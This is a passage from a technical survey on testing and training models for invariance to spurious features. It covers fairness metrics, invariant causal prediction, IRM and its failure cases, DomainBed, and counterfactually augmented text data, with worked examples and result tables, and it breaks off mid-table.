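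*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a simpler check for length. It groups the preferred responses to mathematics problems by length and measures how much the average reward differs between groups. Because it uses only preferred responses, the check is similar to a test of independence given the label. However, it can miss a dependence on length, since two groups can have the same average reward but very different spreads. The averages might also differ for a legitimate reason, for example if long solutions tend to answer harder problems and are more often flawed.

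Even the right condition depends on assumptions about the data. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that something may influence both Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect. For example, if impatient customers write shorter and more negative reviews, the helpfulness model that relies only on detail will violate outright independence.

### Changing the mix of hospitals and labels

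Tan and colleagues study clinical notes from several sources. In one of their examples, a model detects mentions of drug abuse. If one hospital deliberately collected notes from patients with drug problems, the model might learn to treat that hospital's abbreviations as a sign of drug abuse.

A tester can look for this without rewriting any notes. If the model's outputs are independent of the hospital given the label, its overall error rate should stay the same when the link between hospital and label changes, as long as the label stays equally common. The tester can draw several test sets from the same notes, each with a different link, and compare the error rates.

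Tan and colleagues trained models on data in which the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then gradually weakened and reversed this association in the test data. On all three datasets with distinct sources, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell almost linearly as the test data diverged from the training data. When the association was fully reversed, an ordinary model that predicted deaths from hospital notes was right only 37% of the time in that group. Balancing the training data raised this to 47%, while most methods designed to produce invariance made little difference.

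These results are good evidence that the ordinary models used features of the source. A flat line would have been weaker evidence that they didn't use them, for reasons that also apply to a well-known debate about fairness.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Fairness researchers had met the same conditions under other names. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Auditors can't observe this directly, so they often compare groups instead:

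- *Demographic parity* requires the model to give a positive prediction equally often in each group. This is outright independence.
- *Equalized odds* requires the same among people with the same actual outcome. This is independence given the label.
- *Calibration* requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of actual outcomes in each group.

Anthis and Veitch work out when each of three fairness metrics matches counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity matches it when police record a larger share of one group's crimes, although both groups commit crimes equally often. Equalized odds matches it when a dataset includes only patients who had lab tests, and both illness and wealth make a test more likely. Calibration matches it when a bank has data only on people who chose to borrow from it, and that choice depended on their group and finances.

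They checked this by adding each kind of bias to an income dataset and building a counterfactually fair model for it. The table shows the difference between groups on each metric, where a difference of 0 is a pass.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection that depends on the outcome | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
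| Selection that depends on the inputs | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Each model passed only the matching metric. An auditor who always used demographic parity would have rejected two of these three fair models.

Anthis and Veitch also claim the converse, that any model passing the matching metric is counterfactually fair. They assume *faithfulness*, which means that no causal effects happen to cancel exactly.

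Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, go further and argue that the two ideas are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies with a counterexample. Suppose a model rates people by how many standard deviations their test score is above or below their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the ratings have the same distribution in each, so the model satisfies demographic parity. But someone one standard deviation above average in one group might have been average in the other, and so received a different rating. Whether this is so depends on the correlation between the scores a person would get in each group, and nobody has both scores. The equivalence holds if group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount, but Silva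 points out that not even an experiment could confirm this assumption.

### Correlation with the label and relevance to it

Testers also shouldn't judge an attribute by its correlation with the label. Eisenstein distinguishes correlation from causal relevance using restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was delicious." If most sentences about pizza are positive and most about sushi are negative, "pizza" is a spurious cue that predicts the label without affecting it, like "Denver" in the airline tweets.

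A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of four sentences:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | positive |
| The pizza was not disappointing. | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing. | negative |
| The pizza was not delicious. | negative |

Half the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "not", so neither word predicts the label by itself. But adding or removing "not" always reverses the label. A tester who concluded from the lack of correlation that the model should ignore "not" would be demanding over-invariance.

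Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious correlation usefully requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies this to features that researchers commonly call spurious. A director's name is irrelevant to the sentiment of a film review, so an invariance test is appropriate. Negation is *necessary* in many sentences, meaning that changing it is likely to change the label, but it isn't *sufficient* to determine the label, so the model should use it together with its context.

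Testing for excessive reliance on a necessary feature means keeping the feature and changing the context, which can make the examples harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues looked at sentence pairs in which nearly all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, but the second doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa-large got 94% of such pairs right when they came from the benchmark it was trained on, and 56% when they came from a special test set with unfamiliar grammar, which may account for part of the drop.

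### Why independence is not enough

The four pizza sentences follow the XOR pattern of the earlier mixed model, in which changing either factor reverses the result. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses the same pattern to show that a model can satisfy every independence condition and still change its output whenever Z changes. In the paper's example, Z and a hidden factor U are independent fair coin flips, and the output is Z XOR U.

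Film reviews could produce this pattern. Suppose half of reviewers write long reviews of comedies and short ones of dramas, and the other half do the reverse. Their habits have nothing to do with whether they liked the film. A model labels every long review favorable:

| Reviewer's habit | If the film is a comedy | If the film is a drama |
|---|---|---|
| Writes more about comedies | long, "favorable" | short, "unfavorable" |
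| Writes more about dramas | short, "unfavorable" | long, "favorable" |

The model labels half of all comedy reviews and half of all drama reviews favorable. The same is true among reviews with any given rating, so its output is independent of genre, both overall and given the label. It would also produce a flat line in the test that changes the mix. Yet every output would have been different if each film had belonged to the other genre.

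This model is right only half the time, so its accuracy would reveal the problem. A less extreme version would be harder to detect. Suppose 70% of reviews state the opinion plainly, in both genres and at every rating, and the model reads these correctly but relies on length for the other 30%. It is then right about 85% of the time and still meets both conditions, but changing the genre would flip 30% of its outputs.

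Fawkes and Evans work out the possible range for a yes-or-no output. In the film example, there are four types of reviewer: those whose reviews the model would label favorable for both genres, for neither, only for a comedy, or only for a drama. If the model labels the same share q of comedy and drama reviews favorable, and reviewers of every type are equally likely to review each genre, then the comedy-only and drama-only types must be equally common. Each can make up at most q of all reviewers, and at most 1 − q, so the share of outputs that would flip if the genre changed is between 0 and 2 × min(q, 1 − q).

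| Share labeled favorable in both genres | Share of outputs that could flip |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 80% | 0% to 40% |
| 95% | 0% to 10% |

The limits in the table come from the rates, not from the independence. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions can by itself bound the share of unchanged cases. The same arithmetic also works within each rating, where the model's accuracy gives the rates. If the film model is right on 95% of reviews at each rating in both genres, and genre is otherwise unrelated to how people write, at most 10% of its outputs could flip. Independence combined with high accuracy is therefore much better evidence of invariance than independence alone.

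They also prove that, for variables with a limited number of values, exactly invariant models make up a vanishingly small fraction of those that satisfy the independence conditions. In the film example, exact invariance requires that there be no reviewers of the last two types. The result is about a mathematical space of possible models and doesn't show how often training produces a nearly invariant one. Most testers would accept a model that would flip one output in a million, even though it is not invariant by this definition.

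Independence can still support a claim about groups. If a tester has accounted for everything that could distort the comparison between values of Z, independence shows that changing Z would leave the overall distribution of outputs the same, although the labels of individual reviews might still change. That might be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model gives comedies better ratings on average.

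### When the attribute affects everything

Fawkes and Evans show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are almost always constants, such as a model that labels every tweet "negative".

The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. Suppose writing about a comedy instead of a drama adds exactly two exclamation marks to every review. Changing the genre would then never change whether a review has an odd or even number of exclamation marks, so an invariant model could use that property. If a comedy added only one exclamation mark to a few reviews, the model would no longer be invariant.

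This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, since a person's race or sex may affect almost everything in their records. For text, the result depends on what counts as a variable. If we treat a whole review as one variable, genre affects it, and the only invariant models are almost always constant ones. If we treat each phrase separately, genre may have no effect on "I wanted my money back", and a model can use that phrase. Someone who knows how people write has to decide whether this is realistic.

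A small number of natural pairs could expose a dependence that even a million unpaired reviews would not. If 20 reviewers each wrote about a comedy and a drama that they liked equally, the model that labels reviews by length would give different labels to the two reviews in every pair. The pairs would be imperfect, because the films would differ in more than genre.

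## Invariance across data sources and invariant risk minimization

Testers who have no edited pairs may have data from several sources, such as different hospitals or years. Each source is an *environment*, a setting with its own distribution of inputs and labels. If "Denver" is correlated with complaints in winter but not in summer, it is probably a spurious cue, whereas a phrase such as "never flying with you again" should be correlated with complaints all year.

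Invariance across data sources concerns the relation between a feature and the label, rather than a model's output as in a city swap, so researchers can check it before they have a model.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical method for finding causes. If we know all the direct causes of a variable Y, the relation between Y and those causes should stay the same whatever happens to other variables, provided nothing interferes with Y itself. Their method has three steps:

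1. For every subset of the variables, test whether the best rule for predicting Y, and the spread of its errors, are the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

Suppose a river's depth depends on rainfall and random variation, and a gauge measures the depth with random error. We express rainfall, depth and the gauge reading as differences from their averages, in units where one unit of rain adds one unit of depth. The random variation in depth and the gauge's error each have a variance of 1. Rainfall has a variance of 1 in the first year and 4 in the second, and nothing else changes.

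| Used to predict depth | Best rule, year 1 | Best rule, year 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (error variance 2) | 0 (error variance 5) | no |
| Rain | 1 × rain | 1 × rain | yes |
| Gauge | 0.67 × gauge | 0.83 × gauge | no |
| Rain and gauge | 0.5 × rain + 0.5 × gauge | 0.5 × rain + 0.5 × gauge | yes |

Two subsets pass, and rain is the only variable they share, so the method returns rain. One of them also includes the gauge, even though its reading is an effect of the depth. That subset passes because the gauge was equally reliable in both years, and it would fail if the data included a third year with a faulty gauge.

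The last step protects against such cases. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a real cause, because the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no variable outside it can appear in every passing subset. The guarantee assumes that the environments don't act on Y directly and, in its main form, that no hidden variable influences Y.

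Because the method is this cautious, it often reports no variables. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so no variable belongs to every passing subset. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution.

### The IRM objective

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, such as rainfall. An image classifier receives only pixels, and no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which learns the features as well as the rule that uses them.

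Let Φ be the part of the model that turns an input into features, w the part that makes a prediction from them, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other w would give a lower error with the same Φ.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the error on the pooled data without this condition. With the usual measures of error and no restriction on the function w, the condition means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every environment. Features that carry no information can also meet this condition, so IRM relies on the error term to exclude them.

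The full problem is hard to solve, because checking each candidate Φ requires finding the best w in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a practical version called IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. If scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and IRMv1 adds a penalty. λ sets the size of the penalty, and when λ is 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

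Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables that form the same chain as rain, depth and gauge. This time, rainfall and the random variation in depth each have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The variance of the gauge's error is still 1.

| Used to predict depth | General rule | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 × rain | 1 × rain | 1 × rain |
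| Gauge | σ²/(σ² + ½) × gauge | 0.95 × gauge | 0.98 × gauge |
| Rain and gauge | 1/(σ² + 1) × rain + σ²/(σ² + 1) × gauge | 0.09 × rain + 0.91 × gauge | 0.05 × rain + 0.95 × gauge |

Only the rain rule has the same coefficient in both environments. ERM fitted to the pooled data would rely almost entirely on the gauge, giving it a coefficient of about 0.94. If the gauge then stuck at 1,000,000, ERM's prediction would be wrong by more than 900,000, while the rain rule would work as well as before.

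But the rain rule is much less accurate when the gauge works. With σ² = 10, its average squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both rain and the gauge. Someone who issues flood warnings would want the gauge, along with a way to notice when it breaks. IRM suits people who expect the gauge to fail and won't be able to tell when it has.

IRM is also less conservative than invariant causal prediction, because it selects the invariant predictor with the lowest error. In the earlier river example, where only the rainfall changed, it would select the rule that uses both rain and gauge.

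### Shape and color

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. They colored each digit red or green so that the color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

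A network trained with ERM classified 87.4% of images correctly in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, because it had learned mainly from color. The IRM network got 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grayscale images got 73.0% in the test environment, so IRM achieved most of the test accuracy possible without color.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced this task to two bits, so the answers can be calculated exactly. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Shape disagrees with the label at rate a, and color disagrees at rate b. The training environments, written (a, b), are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2).

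When the shape is +1, the average label is 1 − 2a, which is 0.5 in both environments. When the color is +1, the average label is 1 − 2b, which is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Only the relation with shape is stable, so IRM predicts 0.5 or −0.5 from shape alone. ERM uses both but follows color whenever they disagree, because color matches the label more often.

Kamath and colleagues measure loss as half the squared difference between prediction and label, so a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5. If color's correlation with the label reverses after training, so that b is 0.9, IRM's loss stays at 0.375. ERM gets 90% of the labels wrong, and its loss rises to 0.985.

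### When the same principle selects color

If the two bits swap roles, color disagrees with the label at a constant rate of 0.25, while shape disagrees at a rate of 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. Shape's rate could differ this way if people in one place write more neatly. Color now has the stable relation with the label, so IRM predicts from color and ignores shape.

| | Color's error rate varies | Shape's error rate varies |
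|---|---|---|
| Training environments (a, b) | (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.25) |
| IRM follows | shape | color |
| ERM mostly follows | color | shape |
| Test environment, color reversed | (0.25, 0.9) | (0.15, 0.9) |
| IRM: loss and share wrong | 0.375, 25% | 1.025, 90% |
| ERM: loss and share wrong | 0.985, 90% | 0.44, 15% |

In the right-hand column, IRM fully satisfies its objective yet relies entirely on a spurious cue. ERM, which is not designed to avoid spurious cues, does much better.

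A better algorithm could not fix this. The training data in the two columns are identical except that "shape" and "color" are swapped, so any method that uses only the data and the environment labels will select color in the second case if it selects shape in the first. Determining which answer is right requires knowing that the task is about shape.

The example is consistent with the theory behind the method, because the theory assumes that the relation between the target variable and the label is the same everywhere, and here it isn't. But a tester cannot check this assumption from the training data, since the data would look the same if color were the target.

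The same thing can happen outside toy examples. If an airline collects tweets from two equally stormy winters and treats each winter as an environment, "Denver" will correlate equally with complaints in both, while the link between adjectives and sentiment might vary because sarcasm became more fashionable in the second winter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

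Stability across environments therefore favors one feature over a rival only if the rival's link with the label would probably have varied between those environments. For example, tweets from two stormy winters are poor evidence against the rival feature "Denver", even if there are many of them, because its link with the label would probably have been similar in both winters.

### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

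The practical version of IRM can fail even when the environments vary the right cue. Kamath and colleagues show this with environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where shape is more stable and more accurate than color. They compare ERM, the full version of IRM, and the linear version that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

| Environment | ERM loss | Full IRM loss | Linear IRM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
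| Training (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Color reversed (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM depends on color even more than ERM does. It predicts about 0.96 when shape and color are both +1, and about 0.29 when shape is +1 but color is −1. For inputs where it predicts 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so full IRM would reject this predictor. Linear IRM accepts it because it checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would help. No such number helps here, because the predictions near 0.96 are slightly too high, which balances the ones that are too low.

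Adding training environments doesn't solve the problem if b is below 0.28 in all of them, because linear IRM still selects the same predictor. The problem affects only the model's confidence, though. All three predictors give the label that matches the shape, so each is wrong on only 10% of inputs even after color reverses.

When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a colored-digit version of this example, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, not worse. On the original Colored MNIST, it did clearly better than ERM. But they point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by looking at results in the test environment. If the settings had been chosen by IRM's own objective on the training environments, the selected network would have had a notably higher test loss than one that always predicts 0.

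Limited data also causes a problem, because two samples never show exactly the same relation between shape and label. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape's error rate was exactly 0.25 and changed the rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. They made similarly small changes to color's error rates. No useful predictor was exactly invariant after these changes, so linear IRM learned to predict 0 for everything. IRMv1 tolerates such noise if λ is moderate, but nobody had a principled way to choose λ.

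### How many environments does IRM need?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. Their theorem assumes that the label is a linear function of hidden causal features plus independent noise, and that the input is a linear mixture of those features and others. It also requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation (roughly, the number of separate features it keeps). With 100 dimensions and 10 features, that comes to 100 environments. They called this number pessimistic because two environments had been enough in their Colored MNIST experiment. They had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

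Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a simpler threshold for classification. They assume that each label has the same frequency in every environment and that two groups of hidden features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label. The distributions of the *invariant* features are the same in every environment, while those of the *environmental* features vary. The model's input is a mixture of both groups from which the original features could in principle be recovered, and the model has unlimited data from each environment.

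If the mixture is linear and there are more environments than environmental dimensions, then, apart from some degenerate cases, any useful predictor that satisfies IRM's condition relies only on the invariant features. If the number of environments is equal or smaller, and the environmental averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the condition and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM will select it over the invariant one.

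For example, suppose scans from two hospitals have two environmental features, tint and brightness, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the first hospital, tint averages +2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones, while brightness averages +1 and −1. In the second, the averages for tint and brightness are swapped. Neither feature has a stable relation with illness, but their sum averages +3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones in both hospitals.

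The sum therefore looks invariant, and using it misclassifies under 2% of patients. Using a real sign of disease that averages +1 and −1 would misclassify about 16%. If a third hospital has averages of 3 for tint and 1 for brightness, the sum averages 4 there, unlike in the first two, and no other combination of the two features works equally well in all three. Three environments are enough for IRM to reject these two environmental features, but real scans could differ between hospitals in hundreds of ways.

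For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look invariant in training and fail elsewhere. They construct one that ignores the environmental features when an input resembles the training data and otherwise behaves like the ERM model. It matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, and its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental dimensions grows. In an environment sufficiently unlike those in training, it makes the same predictions as the ERM model on almost every input. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, it misclassifies nearly every input.

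This result relies on the environmental features staying close to their averages, as they do under a high-dimensional normal distribution. The claim about reversal also assumes that the ERM model's use of these features works reasonably well in each training environment. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. Still, its existence means that a near-zero penalty cannot guarantee good behavior in new environments.

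### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for training on several environments and predicting in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had helped create IRM, compared nine of these methods, including IRM and ERM, on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their software, DomainBed, tested every method with the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings. They trained 45,900 networks for the comparison.

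Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. On four of the datasets, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points above the previous record. Specialized methods had evidently looked better partly because they were compared with weak versions of ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without data from the new environment. This requirement is particularly hard to meet for IRM. If developers choose λ by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, they will favor models that use the spurious cue, because the cue still works there. They could instead hold out one whole environment, but Colored MNIST has only two for training, and with only one left, IRM becomes ERM because there are no environments to compare.

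The comparison is better evidence that IRM did not help with typical benchmarks of the time than that it cannot remove a spurious cue. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments differed in the kind of picture, for example photographs or sketches, but probably not in the relation between picture and label. Such differences were less likely to hurt ERM's performance than a cue that reverses.

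### Later experiments with text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on three text datasets in which they linked a cue with the label. The link was strong in both training environments, but stronger in one than in the other, and it reversed in the test environment. They created the link in three ways: by inserting words chosen according to the label, by letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted words, and by selecting examples in which a cue and the label agreed.

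The table shows accuracy after the reversal, first for ERM and then for IRMv1.

| Source of the link | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topics of news articles | Genres of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| Hidden factor | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, but 2 to 12 percentage points worse on data that resembled the training environments, where the cue was still useful. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the cue equally strong in both training environments, IRMv1 lost its advantage and behaved like ERM. Its accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the difference between the training environments grew.

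Two environments were enough here, although the theorems might seem to require many more. This makes sense if each dataset had roughly one environmental dimension, the cue that the researchers varied. They also kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, which left little capacity to learn the kind of nonlinear predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a more natural test, using the link between gender and profession in real biographies as the cue. For each of ten pairs of professions, they sampled biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link for testing. Average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRMv1. On the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 improved accuracy from 8% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing.

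Grunenwald and colleagues combined IRM with something close to an invariance test. They added the names of two actors to some film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. They then compared the models' accuracy on the same test reviews with no added name, a name that fit the label, and a name that didn't.

| Name added to the review | ERM | IRMv1, λ = 100 |
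|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 72% |
| Fits the label | 87% | 73% |
| Contradicts the label | 57% | 67% |

IRMv1 greatly reduced the effect of the names but did not remove it, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by about 4 points. The average effects may understate the remaining sensitivity to names, because opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel. A milder penalty (λ = 10) kept accuracy across all the test reviews slightly above ERM's, but most of the sensitivity remained. A developer who trains with IRM should therefore still test the finished model with edited pairs.

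In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the cue and made sure it varied. Grunenwald and colleagues note that an earlier study of natural language inference found little benefit from IRM with the existing genres of the MNLI benchmark as environments. IRM worked better there once the environments differed in how common a known bias was. But a developer who knows the cue can often use simpler remedies, such as balancing the training data.

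### Why IRM underperformed

Lopez-Paz, writing in December 2026, gives two reasons for IRM's limited success. A label carries only a few bits of information, so many mechanisms can explain the same labels. The optimization problem is also very hard, which led researchers to use approximations such as IRMv1.

Recent theory supports the second reason. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, describe problems in which exhaustive search can identify the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can find it if a related statistical problem is as hard as they assume. They also measure how much the environments differ, and for one kind of shift, halving this difference quadruples the data needed to recover the invariant features.

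Lopez-Paz hopes that the written reasoning of language models, which can reveal more than a label, will ease the first problem. Such reasoning would not help with the swapped version of the two-bit example, where IRM selects color even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm. Fixing that requires better environments, and Lopez-Paz agrees that the lack of a "golden recipe" for choosing them remains a central obstacle.

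The right choice of environments depends on what should count as stable. Lopez-Paz warns against using time periods as environments when a model has to keep learning, because the model would discard anything new. If an airline starts flying to a new city, complaints about that route will appear only in the latest period, but the model should still learn to recognize them. Unrelated groups of users would be better environments, since a pattern that appears in all of them at once is more likely to be real.

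A developer with a single pool of data can also create environments by dividing it. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the dividing variable is not an effect of the label. Dividing the airline's tweets by month would meet this condition, because a customer's anger does not change the date. Dividing them by whether the airline apologized would not, because angry customers are more likely to get an apology. A division that meets the condition may still fail to reveal that a link is unstable. Dividing by month would show that "Denver" loses its link with complaints outside the stormy winter, but dividing by the customer's age probably wouldn't, because storms delay passengers of every age.

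## When invariance has been trained into the model

A developer whose sentiment model fails city swaps can add the swapped tweets to the training data, give both versions the same label, and train again. The model will probably pass the next test. Its label will then no longer depend on whether a tweet says "Denver" or "Dallas", but the pass will be much weaker evidence that the model relies on the customer's opinion than a pass without this training.

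This follows from the earlier rule that a pass favors the opinion model over a rival only to the extent that the rival was likely to fail. Suppose a rival that relies on a mix of surface cues has a 50% chance of passing without training on swapped tweets. A pass then doubles the odds in favor of the opinion model. If training on swapped tweets raises the rival's chance to 98%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.02.

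### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

Developers train models on two kinds of edited examples. *Label-preserving* edits change irrelevant content, such as the city, and keep the label. *Label-flipping* edits change relevant content, for example by turning a complaint into praise, and reverse the label. The first kind corresponds to invariance tests and the second to directional tests. A model trained only on label-preserving edits may become over-invariant, because those examples don't penalize it for ignoring relevant content.

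Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use both kinds to train reward models. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, the researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so the reward model learns to score them equally even if one is longer or better formatted. This training raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

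### Counterfactually augmented data

The best-known early work on label-flipping edits is Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid online workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The originals and revisions together are called *counterfactually augmented data*.

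Editing reviews to reverse their opinion can weaken a spurious cue that no editor has thought about. A linear model trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The editors left such words alone, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

The table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews for a linear model and for BERT.

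| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The high scores on revised reviews are less impressive than they look, because the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the revised reviews for both training and testing. The linear model trained only on revisions got 91% of revised test reviews right but only 58% of ordinary ones, probably because it had learned which words the workers tended to insert, such as "great" and "amazing".

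Text from other sources is a better test. BERT scored higher when trained on the combined data than on the same amount of original data, with 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. The edits therefore improved its performance on unedited text.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset based on image captions. After training on 8,300 original pairs, BERT got 77.8% of ordinary pairs right, but only 44.6% of pairs with a revised premise. After training on the same number of pairs, some original and some revised, it got 73.5% of the ordinary pairs and 64.6% of the revised-premise pairs right.

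### When editors change only some of the relevant features

Later attempts to use such data had mixed results. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a premise says that two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The word "two" now appears with both labels, so a simple model learns to ignore it. That model will fail on an example where an editor instead changed "two" to "three".

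Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and three groups of features tend to have the same sign as the label: relevant features that editors change (r₁), relevant features that they leave alone (r₂), and spurious features (s). A typical example and its edited partner look like this:

| | r₁ | r₂ | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | + | + | + | + |
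| Edited | − | + | + | − |

In the combined data, r₂ and s both occur equally often with each label, so ordinary least squares gives each a weight of zero. This is the right weight for s, but the model also ignores r₂, which is relevant. If editors changed every relevant feature, the model wouldn't ignore any of them, and it would be ideal.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the relevant information is in r₁. Let *a* be its share of the relevant features' total strength, where a group's strength is the squared length of its average value for positive examples. Joshi and He compare each model's predictions with those of the ideal model on test data where s carries no information. They assume that the relevant features together have a strength of 1, that the spurious features do too, and that every feature has a variance of 1 within each class. The average squared difference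 from the ideal model is then

- 1/6 without edited data;
- (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) with it.

If *a* is 0.75, edited data reduce the error from 0.17 to 0.07. If *a* is 0.25, they increase it to 0.30. Joshi and He's definitions imply that the errors with and without edited data are equal when *a* is 0.5, though they give the threshold as 0.767. With either threshold, editing too few of the relevant features produces a larger error than editing none.

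To see whether this happens with real text, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and the baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
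|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

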